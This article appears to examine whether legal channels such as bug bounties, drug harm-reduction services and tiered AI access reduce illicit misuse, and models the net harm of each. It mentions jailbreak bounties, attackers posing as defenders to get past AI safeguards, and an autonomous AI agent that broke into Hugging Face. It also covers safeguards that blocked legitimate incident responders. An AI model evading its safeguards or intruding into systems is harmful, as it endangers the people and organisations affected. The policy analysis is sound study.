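# Do legal channels for risky activities reduce illicit misuse? Evidence from bug bounties, drug policy and AI access

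## Legal channels for risky activities, and the dispute about them

A sanctioned outlet, or legal channel, is a permitted and supervised way to do something that an authority otherwise bans, blocks or punishes. Governments and companies open such channels for activities that are dangerous but useful, or that people will continue regardless of the rules. Examples include breaking into computers, injecting heroin and, more recently, getting an AI model to write attack code. People in drug policy and computer security have long disputed whether these channels draw people away from misuse or encourage it, and AI companies now face the same question.

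A security engineer and a criminal can both ask an AI model, in the same words, to write a working exploit for a published software vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it, for instance to run commands on somebody else's server. The engineer wants to check that a repair holds, while the criminal wants to break into companies that have not yet made the repair. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts exploit development in a class it calls high-risk dual use, where legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Milder requests are ambiguous too, since someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may be fixing a product or preparing an attack, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out.

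An AI developer can refuse everyone, help everyone, or provide a sanctioned outlet by finding out who is asking and answering accordingly. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for an exploit of a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model declines, and may offer a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For a user the company has vetted, the same model writes the exploit, but it declines to run it against a live server. Only a more permissive version, which the company was then giving to defenders of critical infrastructure, builds a tool for this and tries it on a practice machine.

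Refusing everyone also hinders legitimate users, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. The company, which hosts AI models for download, was fighting off an autonomous AI agent that had broken into its systems. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its security team first tried a leading American model, but the model's guardrails got in the way. Such models, the company wrote, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The intruder was later found to be an agent built with OpenAI's technology. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (Aaj TV, 2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards brought Hugging Face into its vetted-access programme.

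A safeguard classifier stopped the defenders. Developers run this separate model to screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, in addition to training the main model to decline some requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests too, as a "safety margin". A wider margin stops more attackers but also more honest engineers, and no setting removes this trade-off as long as the classifier sees only the text. Some users try to get past the classifier. An input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests.

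### Four forms of outlet

Bug bounties are the most familiar legal channel of this kind in computing. A software maker pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities under rules that typically name the systems they may probe and the methods they may not use. Many programmes are open to anyone. The most valuable find is usually a zero-day, a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about. The company supervises hunters only lightly, since it sees their reports but rarely the work that led to them, and the law partly makes up for this. In the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but since May 2022 Department of Justice policy has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw,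 carried out so as to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to make systems of that kind safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owner and calls it research.

A jailbreak bounty applies the same idea to the safeguards of an AI model. Testers may try to extract forbidden answers, which would get an ordinary user blocked, and the developer pays them if they succeed and report how. In one programme Anthropic gave testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the guarded model answered all ten in detail. Access is usually narrower than in a bug bounty. OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards, and applicants state their affiliation and experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start. Anthropic has let invited testers attack a safety system in a controlled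 environment before releasing it to the public. Because the developer runs the system under attack, it can watch the attempts as they happen, which a software maker cannot do when a hunter examines a program on their own computer. Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people came across on social media and public forums, so the person reporting a jailbreak need not have carried it out.

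In tiered access, also called trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out the basic arrangement for cybersecurity, in which the developer blocks requests for exploits from most users, allows them from authorised users, and logs what those users do. Tiered access gives users a capability they can apply to real work, whereas a jailbreak bounty only pays them for showing that a safeguard fails, so the supervision is heavier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers and admits individuals only to the lowest. All three tiers forbid extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working).

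Harm-reduction services, which come from drug policy, are meant to lower the damage from a risky activity without requiring people to stop. In a supervised consumption room, people inject or smoke drugs they have bought illegally, while staff provide clean equipment and step in if someone overdoses. In heroin-assisted treatment, doctors prescribe pharmaceutical heroin, usually to long-term users for whom other treatments have failed, and patients generally inject it at the clinic under a nurse's supervision. This treatment gives users a legal supply to switch to, whereas a consumption room only gives them a legal place to use drugs from the illegal supply.

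### Two opposed predictions

Supporters of legal channels predict switching, meaning that people who would have misused a capability will use the legal channel instead. For example, someone who would have sold a vulnerability to criminals will sell it to the product's maker, and someone who would have bought street heroin will go to a clinic. Supporters also predict that once honest users have a recognised route, the people who avoid it will stand out, and the police or the developer can concentrate on them.

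In security, this is roughly the thinking behind Cyber Choices, a programme of Britain's National Crime Agency that steers young people with hacking skills towards legal uses for them. In drug policy, the best-known proponents are the Swiss health authorities, who began prescribing heroin in 1994, and the wider harm-reduction movement. The AI version relies mainly on the second half of the argument. *Asymmetry by Design* argues that controlled access would help developers identify and prevent misuse, including by people with stolen credentials. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) likewise combines broad access for vetted defenders with monitoring meant to identify threat actors and compromised accounts. Neither document relies much on would-be attackers signing up and switching to legitimate use.

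Opponents predict that legal channels make things worse. They argue that a channel makes the activity respectable and brings in new people, some of whom go on to misuse what they learn (growth). They also argue that illicit activity becomes harder to detect because it resembles the permitted kind (cover), and that goods, knowledge or access can pass from the legal channel into illicit use (leakage). These claims are separate, so an opponent who is wrong about growth could still be right about cover.

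In a 2005 essay, the security engineer Marcus Ranum argued against making hacking respectable. In a passage that a reader quoted in the comments under Schneier (2005), *Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security"*, he wrote that giving hackers stock options, buying their books and paying them to test one's systems discourages hacking about as well as scattering bread crumbs under the stove gets rid of cockroaches. Lawyers worried more that attackers would use legal protections as cover. When the Justice Department announced its good-faith policy, Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* warned that it might encourage attackers to pose as genuine researchers. In drug policy, the prominent argument is that legal channels draw in new users. Rod Rosenstein, then the US deputy attorney general, wrote in 2018 that injection sites normalise drug use and signal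 to teenagers that the government thinks illegal drugs can be safe.

In AI, the second prediction is so far more a set of worries than a school of thought, and the companies running the channels share some of them. Aaj TV reported that attackers have already got models to help them by posing as defenders, and this makes developers wary of easing their safeguards. OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, "whether from misuse or misalignment" (that is, from the user or from the model itself). In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan for wider access with Anthropic's preference for tight control. Anthropic had just limited its strongest model to a small group of organisations, but by August it was also widening access, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities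 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

The American government has at times been stricter than either company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Citing press reports, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) attributes the order to another company's warning that researchers had bypassed the models' guardrails. That concern is about leakage; recruitment, a major issue in the drug debate, has played little part here.

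Tiered access also has critics who think it is too restrictive. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants every defender to have powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones", as Aaj TV quoted him. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, told his followers that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble, according to Forlini. Their argument depends on displacement, in which people blocked by one supplier move to another supplier or to a weaker tool. If attackers can download an open-weight model, restrictions on closed models mostly stop people who follow the rules. There is some evidence for the premise. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, found that open-weight models answer much of what the leading closed models refuse. But restrictions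 may still be useful, depending on how much better the closed model is at the dangerous task, and that gap changes with every release. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, drew a more moderate lesson from the Hugging Face affair in the Aaj TV report. He would keep the safeguards but replace blanket refusal with "controlled capability allocation", which is another term for tiered access.

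### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute stays unresolved because people answer different questions. The first is whether the channel is useful in itself, for example because a bug bounty finds flaws worth fixing or an AI model offered to vetted users helps defenders do their work. The second is whether it reduces illicit misuse, so that fewer people break into systems, buy street heroin or extract weapons advice from AI models than would without it. The third is whether it reduces total harm, counting all its effects, including those on people who never use it.

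A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. When the US Department of Justice announced its good-faith policy, Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, called computer security research "a key driver of improved cybersecurity". She may well have been right, but that would not show whether any criminal had switched to legal work. A bounty that paid only people who would never have broken the law would still be worth running because it gets flaws fixed, but it would have no effect on the number of attackers.

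A legal channel can reduce harm without reducing misuse, and it can also reduce misuse while increasing harm. A drug consumption room, for example, may prevent deaths even if its visitors buy as much from dealers as before. Another channel could persuade many amateurs to switch to legal activity but leak one powerful tool to a competent gang, which would leave fewer misusers but more damage. Counting offenders or patched flaws is therefore not enough on its own to judge a channel's effect.

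The main argument for giving defenders better AI is that it will reduce total harm, which hardly depends on people switching from illicit to legal channels. "Attackers will not wait," OpenAI writes in its action plan, and it proposes equipping trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. On this view, the policy may succeed even if misuse rises for a while, provided defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it notes the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from published vulnerability reports than attackers do. These claims depend on timing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive tools become widely available, but this period does defenders little good if they are slow to install fixes.

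Anyone deciding whether to open a legal channel therefore has to say which of these effects would justify it. A company that wants its software repaired can judge a bounty by comparing the repairs with their cost. A health ministry that has promised voters less street dealing has to show that its clinic reduces misuse, which is harder because it requires knowing what the clients would have done if the clinic had never opened.

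## Estimating the net effect of a legal channel

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a legal channel, so any judgment about its effect depends on a model, even if the model is only a hunch that one effect outweighs another. Drug policy researchers have a simple model that makes such hunches explicit. Economists who study the wildlife trade have added stigma and the cost of hiding illegal goods, which that model lacks.

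### Amount of use and harm per use

Drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter proposed in 2001 that total harm equals the amount of use multiplied by the average harm of each use. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of a report on tobacco, gives their fuller version, in which the amount of use is the number of users multiplied by how much each of them uses. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it shows when two people who seem to disagree are talking about different factors.

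MacCoun complained in *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"* (2011) that one side of the drug debate often argues that legalisation will increase use, while the other argues that it will reduce the harm of each use. Both can be right, in which case the effect on total harm depends on which change is larger. MacCoun combined price estimates from five experts, himself included, with the Dutch experience of tolerated cannabis shops. He concluded that legalisation in California could plausibly come close to doubling cannabis use, though he stressed that he was not predicting it. If use did double, the average harm per use would have to fall by more than half for total harm to fall.

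Making use safer can also increase the amount of use. The tobacco chapter lists three ways this happens: some people start who would have stayed away, some carry on who would have quit, and some who had already quit relapse. Existing users may also use more. If a policy makes each use 40 per cent less harmful but use rises by a quarter, total harm falls by only 25 per cent. If use rises by two thirds, total harm is unchanged.

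The number of users may be a poor measure of the harm drugs cause, because a small minority of heavy users accounts for most of it, as MacCoun and Martin (2008) point out in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, show that emergency-room cases involving cocaine rose dramatically in the United States while the number of people who reported using the drug fell. Fewer than 4 per cent of the past year's users had sought emergency help for their drug use, so the small group in serious trouble could grow while the larger group of occasional users shrank.

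### Fischer's model of legal and illegal markets

Once a legal channel exists, permitted activity can affect illicit activity in several ways. The economist Carolyn Fischer analyzed these for animal products in *The Complex Interaction of Markets for Endangered Species Products* (2004). She objected to the textbook argument that government sales of lawfully obtained ivory stocks lower the price and make poaching less profitable, because it assumes buyers do not care whether their ivory is legal.

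In her model, law-abiding buyers want only certified ivory, while other buyers choose whatever is cheaper. She explains the consequences for general readers in *Can market incentives from limited, legalized trade in certain products help protect endangered species?*. If law-abiding demand is strong, those buyers take all the certified ivory at a high price, and the black market is unaffected. If their demand is moderate, some certified ivory reaches people who would otherwise have bought from smugglers, and the illegal price falls. As long as the two markets stay separate, a legal sale either reduces the reward for poaching or leaves it unchanged.

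A large legal trade can remove the stigma of buying ivory, which raises demand among law-abiding buyers and leaves less certified ivory for people who would otherwise buy from smugglers. If legal sales are small, the stigma remains, and a larger share of the legal supply goes to people who would have bought illegally. Fischer expects stigma to matter more for things people display, such as ivory, than for things they consume, such as medicinal rhino horn.

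The legal and illegal markets are no longer separate once traders can launder illegal ivory by selling it as certified. Traders have a reason to do this if certified ivory fetches a higher price. Poachers then earn part of that higher price, so the legal trade encourages the poaching it was meant to reduce. Legal trade may also make smuggling easier, for example by lowering the odds of getting caught.

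Confiscating a larger share of poached ivory may lead poachers to kill more elephants, because less ivory reaches buyers and the price rises. A legal trade that weakens confiscation therefore has an uncertain effect on poaching, but one that directly lowers the cost of poaching or laundering could well increase both. Fischer's advice depends on the buyers. Where demand from law-abiding buyers is low, the best policy may be to sell everything. Limited sales may do better where stigma is strong but fragile, and a ban can give poachers the least incentive where law-abiding buyers would demand a lot.

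Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, put similar effects into one equation in order to study a 2008 ivory sale, which they linked to a rise in poaching. In simplified notation, each extra unit sold legally changes the illegal quantity by

(−s + g·s + m·b) / (s + b)

Here s is the amount by which illegal supply grows when the illegal price rises by one unit, and b is the amount by which illegal demand shrinks. Each legal unit also creates extra illegal demand g, for instance because stigma fades, and extra illegal supply m, because smugglers can pass their goods off as legal. The first term, −s, is the effect of buyers switching from illegal to legal goods. If s and b are equal and the legal sale has no side effects, a kilo of legal ivory removes only half a kilo of illegal ivory, because the illegal price falls and the remaining illegal buyers buy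 more.

If g and m are both 0.6, each legal kilo adds a tenth of a kilo to the illegal trade, but the illegal price still falls by exactly as much as it did in the case without side effects. Hsiang and Sekar therefore warn against treating a lower black-market price as proof that a legal sale has worked. Some markets may not follow such curves. Midgette and Gore (2026), in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior*, argue that rarity itself attracts buyers for some luxury wildlife products, so restricting supply can increase demand.

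### A formula for any channel

Many legal channels have no price that anyone could track, since nobody sells a share in a break-in. The same effects can be expressed in people instead:

**Change in harm = k·h·[N(1 − d) + A·c] + T·l·j − N·h**

A negative result means that the channel lowered harm. The values in the table are for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Illicit actors if no channel existed | 1,000 |
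| h | Average harm each of them causes | 1 |
| d | Share of them who switch to the legal channel | 0.10 |
| A | Newcomers whom the channel brings into the activity | 5,000 |
| c | Share of newcomers who turn to illicit use | 0.01 |
| k | Multiplier on harm per illicit actor | 0.8, 1 or 1.2 |
| T | Users admitted to the channel | 2,500 |
| l | Share of admitted users from whom something leaks | 0.004 |
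| j | Average extra harm per leak | 5 |

The square brackets contain the illicit actors who remain once the channel is open, both those who did not switch and the newcomers who went on to misuse the capability. N covers everyone who misuses it, whichever supplier they use, so an attacker who moves to another company's model after one AI developer blocks them still counts.

The last term subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make the same subtraction in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a proposed method for showing that an AI assistant is safe enough to release. They estimate the risk if nobody releases the assistant and the risk if it is released with safeguards, and count only the difference.

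Harm per actor, h, can be split into three factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The number of attackers corresponds to N, and h is the product of the other three.

The multiplier k is the net effect of the channel on those three. If attackers can hide among permitted users, they make more attempts before anyone stops them, and k rises above 1. If a bug bounty leads to repairs, fewer attempts succeed and k falls below 1. It also falls if honest users move to a vetted route and the remaining suspicious requests become easier to spot. A single channel can have all of these effects at once.

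Each effect must be counted under only one term. An attacker who gets into a vetted programme with false papers could count as either leakage or cover, so whoever makes the estimate has to choose one. Fischer's stigma effect belongs under newcomers if it brings in new people and under k if it makes existing offenders more active.

### A worked example

The figures in the table are invented, but T at least is a realistic size. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites OpenAI's description of a trusted-access programme growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

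In the first case, k = 1, so the channel does not change how harmful the remaining offenders are. Of the 1,000 illicit actors, 100 switch, which prevents 100 units of harm. Of the 5,000 newcomers, 50 turn to misuse and add 50 units. Of the 2,500 admitted users, 10 leak something, at 5 units each, which adds another 50. The net effect is zero.

With k = 0.8, the sum is 0.8 × 950 + 50 − 1,000 = −190, and with k = 1.2 it is +190. In both cases, as many people switched, started and leaked as before, and only the amount of harm done by the 950 remaining illicit actors changed.

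Cover and detection can therefore outweigh switching. At k = 0.8, the channel would lower harm by 110 units even if nobody switched. At k = 1.2, about 26 per cent of the illicit actors would have to switch for it to break even. This is because k applies to everyone still active, while switching removes only those who leave. When few people switch, a change of about a tenth in k matters as much as all the switching. Advocates who count reformed hackers and critics who count newly recruited ones may both be focusing on effects smaller than that of k.

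This depends on d being small. If half the illicit actors switched, the channel would reduce harm by 290 units even at k = 1.2. A service that gives heavy heroin users a legal supply might conceivably get that share of its target group to switch. An AI access programme that screens out anyone with a suspicious history seems less likely to do so, because it turns away the people it would most need to convert.

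The net effect also depends on who switches, for the reason MacCoun and Martin give about heavy users. The example assumes that the 100 switchers were average offenders. If they were curious amateurs who caused a tenth of the average harm, their switching prevents 10 units of harm instead of 100, and at k = 1 the channel increases total harm by 90 units. If they were the worst offenders and caused half of all the harm, the channel reduces it by 400 units. A programme could report that 10 per cent of offenders switched in either case, so d should be a share of the harm rather than of the people.

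The formula also assigns no harm to lawful activity inside the channel. This is more realistic for a bug bounty than for a drug service, since a patient on prescribed heroin still runs some risk of overdose. If each switcher kept a third of their former harm, the saving in the example would drop from 100 units to 67. The 4,950 newcomers who never break the law could matter more. At 0.02 units of harm each, they would add 99 units, almost cancelling the original saving. The formula also leaves out benefits to honest users, so a channel with a positive score could still be worth having for the work it makes possible.

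It is hard to put numbers on h and j. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that no common unit can measure "both battered children and burglaries". One can apply the formula separately to deaths, money and so on, but somebody then has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

Even with a single unit, the inputs are uncertain. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would change each factor in one kind of attack. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and switching is harder to estimate than the factors they studied. For most channels, the formula is more useful for finding which input would change the decision than for producing a final figure.

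### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when people expect to lose less from it, for example because an insurer pays for the damage or a safety device makes injury in an accident less likely. This economic idea is behind the warning that making an activity safer or legal will encourage more of it. In the formula, moral hazard mainly affects A, since people who stayed away out of fear may now start. It can also raise k, if existing offenders become bolder, and lower d, if people who would have stopped feel less need to.

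The best-known evidence comes from cars. *Principles of Harm Reduction* reports that people speed more in safer cars, but deaths and injuries still fall on balance. It says later research refuted the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 conclusion that safety features made people drive dangerously enough to more than cancel the benefit. One 1993 study found that air bags cut road deaths by between 14 and 26 per cent, although deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car went up. The chapter also describes four studies of American schools that gave pupils condoms. The studies found little evidence that more pupils had sex as a result.

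So moral hazard can exist but be too weak to cancel a measure's benefits. The chapter cautions against applying such results to other fields. Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, model what happens when a less harmful substitute for an addictive product, such as an e-cigarette or methadone, becomes available. For people already using the original drug, health improves in the long run only if the substitute is mildly addictive. If it is highly addictive, they end up using more of the original drug as well. People who used neither before can only lose by taking up the substitute, and some may move on to the original drug, which would raise c. In the model, use of the original drug can also rise at first and fall later, so a channel that would have worked could look like a failure in an early evaluation.

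In this example, if moral hazard tripled the number of newcomers to 15,000 and the same 1 per cent turned to misuse, harm would rise by 100 units at k = 1. Harm would rise by the same amount if the existing illicit actors each did about a tenth more damage. Emboldening existing offenders may therefore be a larger danger than recruiting new ones, which is what critics of legal channels usually warn about. A count of new users would miss the harm from emboldened offenders.

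Some measures avoid the problem because nobody notices them. The tobacco chapter quotes a finding that drivers show no measurable response to safety measures they cannot see. By the same logic, quietly fixing a flaw that a bounty hunter reported should lower k without making anyone bolder. A promise not to prosecute works only if it is public, so it is more likely to make people bolder.

### When one leak could be catastrophic

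In the example, leakage causes 50 units of harm, a twentieth of the original total. But leakage can outweigh any reduction in misuse if each leak has even a small chance of causing a disaster. Suppose each of the ten leaks has one chance in a thousand of causing a million units of harm. The average harm per leak, j, is then 1,000 units from this risk alone, and the leakage term, T·l·j, comes to 10,000. All the illicit actors together cause only 1,000 units, so even if every one of them switched to the legal channel, expected harm would be ten times what it was before.

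Switching, growth and cover hardly matter at that point. To bring the disaster risk back down to 50 units, the authority would have to admit 12 users instead of 2,500, or cut the leak rate from one in 250 to one in 50,000. A record without disasters would offer little reassurance, because even with ten leaks there is about a 99 per cent chance that nothing terrible happens. For this kind of risk, Clymer and colleagues set a ceiling on expected large-scale harm. Their hypothetical developer has to act before its estimate passes the ceiling, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

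Whether j is that large depends on who could use what leaks. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* contrasts perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, which is of practical use only to something like a state, with a flaw in banking software, which one person could exploit. It also argues that easily discovered information does little extra damage if the only likely misusers are a few highly skilled groups, who probably know it already or soon will. The same information can be risky if many unskilled people would misuse it. So j should include only the harm that the leak adds. If illicit actors can cause the disaster without a leak, h is also enormous, and a channel that helps defenders prevent the disaster could be worth a good deal of leakage.

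A developer has more control over T and l than over j. *Asymmetry by Design* would give the least restricted AI models to organisations such as makers of operating systems and security products, partly because their strong security makes their credentials harder to steal. But it notes that these organisations are valuable targets for foreign governments, so the users with the best security may also face the most capable attackers.

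## Finding out who misuses a capability and who would switch

The share of illicit harm that switching removes, d, depends on who the illicit actors are. A legal channel can attract only people who want what it offers, accept its rules and pass its admission checks, and it reduces misuse only if they then give up some of their illicit work. People break into systems or jailbreak AI models out of curiosity, for status, for money, for a political cause or on a state's orders, and a channel that suits one of these groups may be useless to another.

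| Motive | What a legal channel can offer | What it forbids or cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Permitted targets, good tools, no fear of arrest | Targets outside the agreed list |
| Status | Public credit, rankings, a job | Showing off live break-ins |
| Money | Bounties and wages | Extortion and the sale of stolen data |
| Politics | Tools for protecting one's own side | Attacks on opponents |
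| State orders | Training and better tools | The assigned target |

A curious hacker may be just as happy with a permitted target, and someone who wants money may not mind who pays. Political hackers and state operators usually care about the target itself, so they have little reason to join a channel that forbids it. If they join anyway to get a better tool, they count as leakage.

### Motives of hackers and jailbreakers

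The best-known British work on motives is the National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), which drew on interviews with offenders, agency intelligence and academic studies, though the agency acknowledged that it had interviewed relatively few people. According to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*, police had arrested or cautioned the interviewees, many of whom had started on websites about cheating in or modifying computer games. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* gives the average age of suspects in the agency's 2015 cybercrime cases as 17, against 37 in its drug cases. One interviewee, who had sold attack tools, told officers that a police warning would have made him stop. He may have meant it, but offenders have reasons to tell police that they would have been easy to deter.

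The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found much the same motives as the agency had five years earlier. In a common route into crime, a rival hires a service to knock a young gamer offline with a denial-of-service attack, and the victim finds out how it works and hires a similar service to take revenge. The agency judged, with moderate confidence, that recognition and a sense of belonging were likely key motives for those who went further. It also found that some young customers of attack services did not know they were breaking the law. A warning might be enough to stop them, even without a legal alternative.

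Half the suspects in the Dutch police and prosecutors' 2024 overview of cybercrime were under 26. Floor Jansen, deputy head of the Dutch police's high-tech crime team, told Computable that money was a big part of the attraction, but that young people also wanted to prove themselves.

People who jailbreak AI models give similar reasons, at least those who do it openly. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each for further names. The group included security professionals, academics and a cannabis farm inventory worker. Most did it for fun. Curiosity and worry about the technology were also common motives, and many mentioned the credit they got from others online. A few had professional reasons,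 and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

A jailbreak bounty could offer all of that. But Inie and her colleagues defined the activity they studied as non-malicious and openly shared, and they acknowledged that participants were unlikely to tell them about crimes, so their interviews cannot show what share of all jailbreakers want to do harm.

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) studied people already using a legal channel. They asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Money was the top-rated benefit, followed by learning, enjoyment and protection from legal action. Reputation came near the bottom, which is surprising given how much young offenders seem to value recognition. The differences at the top were small. Under the researchers'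 statistical model, a hunter would rank money above learning about 53 per cent of the time, and above helping others about 75 per cent of the time.

The survey gives some support to the idea of switching, since the hunters were mostly under 30 and wanted things that also attract young offenders. But as Akgul and colleagues point out, it could not reach people who had wanted to hunt bugs but could not start. It also does not show how many hunters would otherwise have broken the law, and that number cannot be inferred from the fact that they enjoy hacking and need money.

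### Attempts to redirect young offenders

Hack_Right, a programme run by Dutch police and prosecutors, tries to convert offenders directly. Computer Weekly's *Young Dutch cyber criminals get re-education rather than jail time* says it is designed for "young and sometimes naive hackers". It places young first-time offenders with organisations that teach them ethical hacking, set them technical assignments and make them reflect on the offence. Few programmes, if any, come closer to offering hackers a legal version of the same activity.

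Nobody has shown that Hack_Right, an intervention for juvenile hackers, reduces reoffending. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* summarises an evaluation, completed in 2021, of 14 pilot programmes. The researchers interviewed 28 people, including developers, staff and participants, and found that the content varied between participants. Staff were generally satisfied, while participants were more critical. The researchers used no control group because they were examining the programme's design and delivery rather than its effects. The published version, *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (2023), concludes that the programme's theory and the consistency of its delivery both need more work.

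Even a good count of reoffending would have been hard to interpret, because there was no normal rate to compare a programme's results with. In an answer to parliament in the 2021–22 session, published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government said it had no figures on how often people who carry out denial-of-service attacks reoffend. Dutch police have since developed a one-day course for people aged 12 to 25, but The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Keeping Young ICT Talent on the Right Path* describes another study of design and delivery.

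Britain's National Crime Agency identified further offences by only nine of the 188 people referred to it for preventive work between 2017 and 2020, or just under 5 per cent. But it could count only detected offences, and it described no comparison group. Many of the 188 might have stopped anyway, since the agency itself writes that most low-level offenders stop after contact with the police or after leaving the communities that encouraged them.

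The strongest evidence that prevention can reduce attacks comes from an advertising campaign. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied the market for booters, websites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for customers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal.

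Collier and colleagues counted attacks with decoy servers and used the United States, where the adverts did not run, as a comparison. During 2017, attacks had been rising in both countries, with a trend of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. While the adverts ran, the British trend fell to −0.1 and the American one rose to 6.8. They concluded that the adverts had caused a clear and lasting reduction. But the study had only one treated country and no random assignment, so anything else that happened in Britain in those months could have contributed.

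Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) point out in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that police were also visiting suspected offenders at home and inviting them to workshops. They evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries, comparing each country with similar ones that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36.1 per cent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 29.6 per cent during one of the Dutch ones. Two significant results in opposite directions look more like noise than a reliable effect. But the estimates were so imprecise that even a 26.9 per cent fall in Denmark was not significant, so the study may have missed a useful effect.

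Even if the original adverts worked, they probably did so by frightening people rather than by offering them an alternative. The British adverts linked to a page of legal alternatives, but in the first month Google showed the adverts about 12,700 times and people clicked only 517 times. Nobody reported how many of the people who clicked took up legal security work. In estimating d, a potential attacker who gives up after reading a warning does not count as a switcher, because the warning would have worked without the legal channel.

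The wording may also matter. In an earlier Dutch test, Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that messages about social consequences, such as spoiling a game for friends, attracted more engagement than the alternatives, including legal warnings. That fits what offenders say about status, although clicking on a message doesn't show that someone changed their behaviour.

Police can also reduce attacks without offering offenders anything. After the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web domains in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, seizures in December 2022 cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks, and another round in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. If a legal channel opens during such an operation, its managers could easily take credit for a fall that the police caused.

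### What AI misuse records show

For AI, the largest set of records comes from Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company had banned more accounts, but the researchers chose those with enough detail to classify the users' techniques. Users of 560 of these accounts had worked on malware with Claude, and users of 54 had used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. The share of accounts the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, though they note that better detection may explain part of the rise.

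Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) sorts accounts by technique and risk rather than by motive, so it cannot show how many of these users a legal channel might have attracted. Its findings do suggest that amateurs matter more than they used to. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, and skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28). If a curious beginner with an AI model can now do serious damage, persuading that beginner to switch to a legal channel is more valuable than it was. But the score measures how worrying a case is rather than the damage it did.

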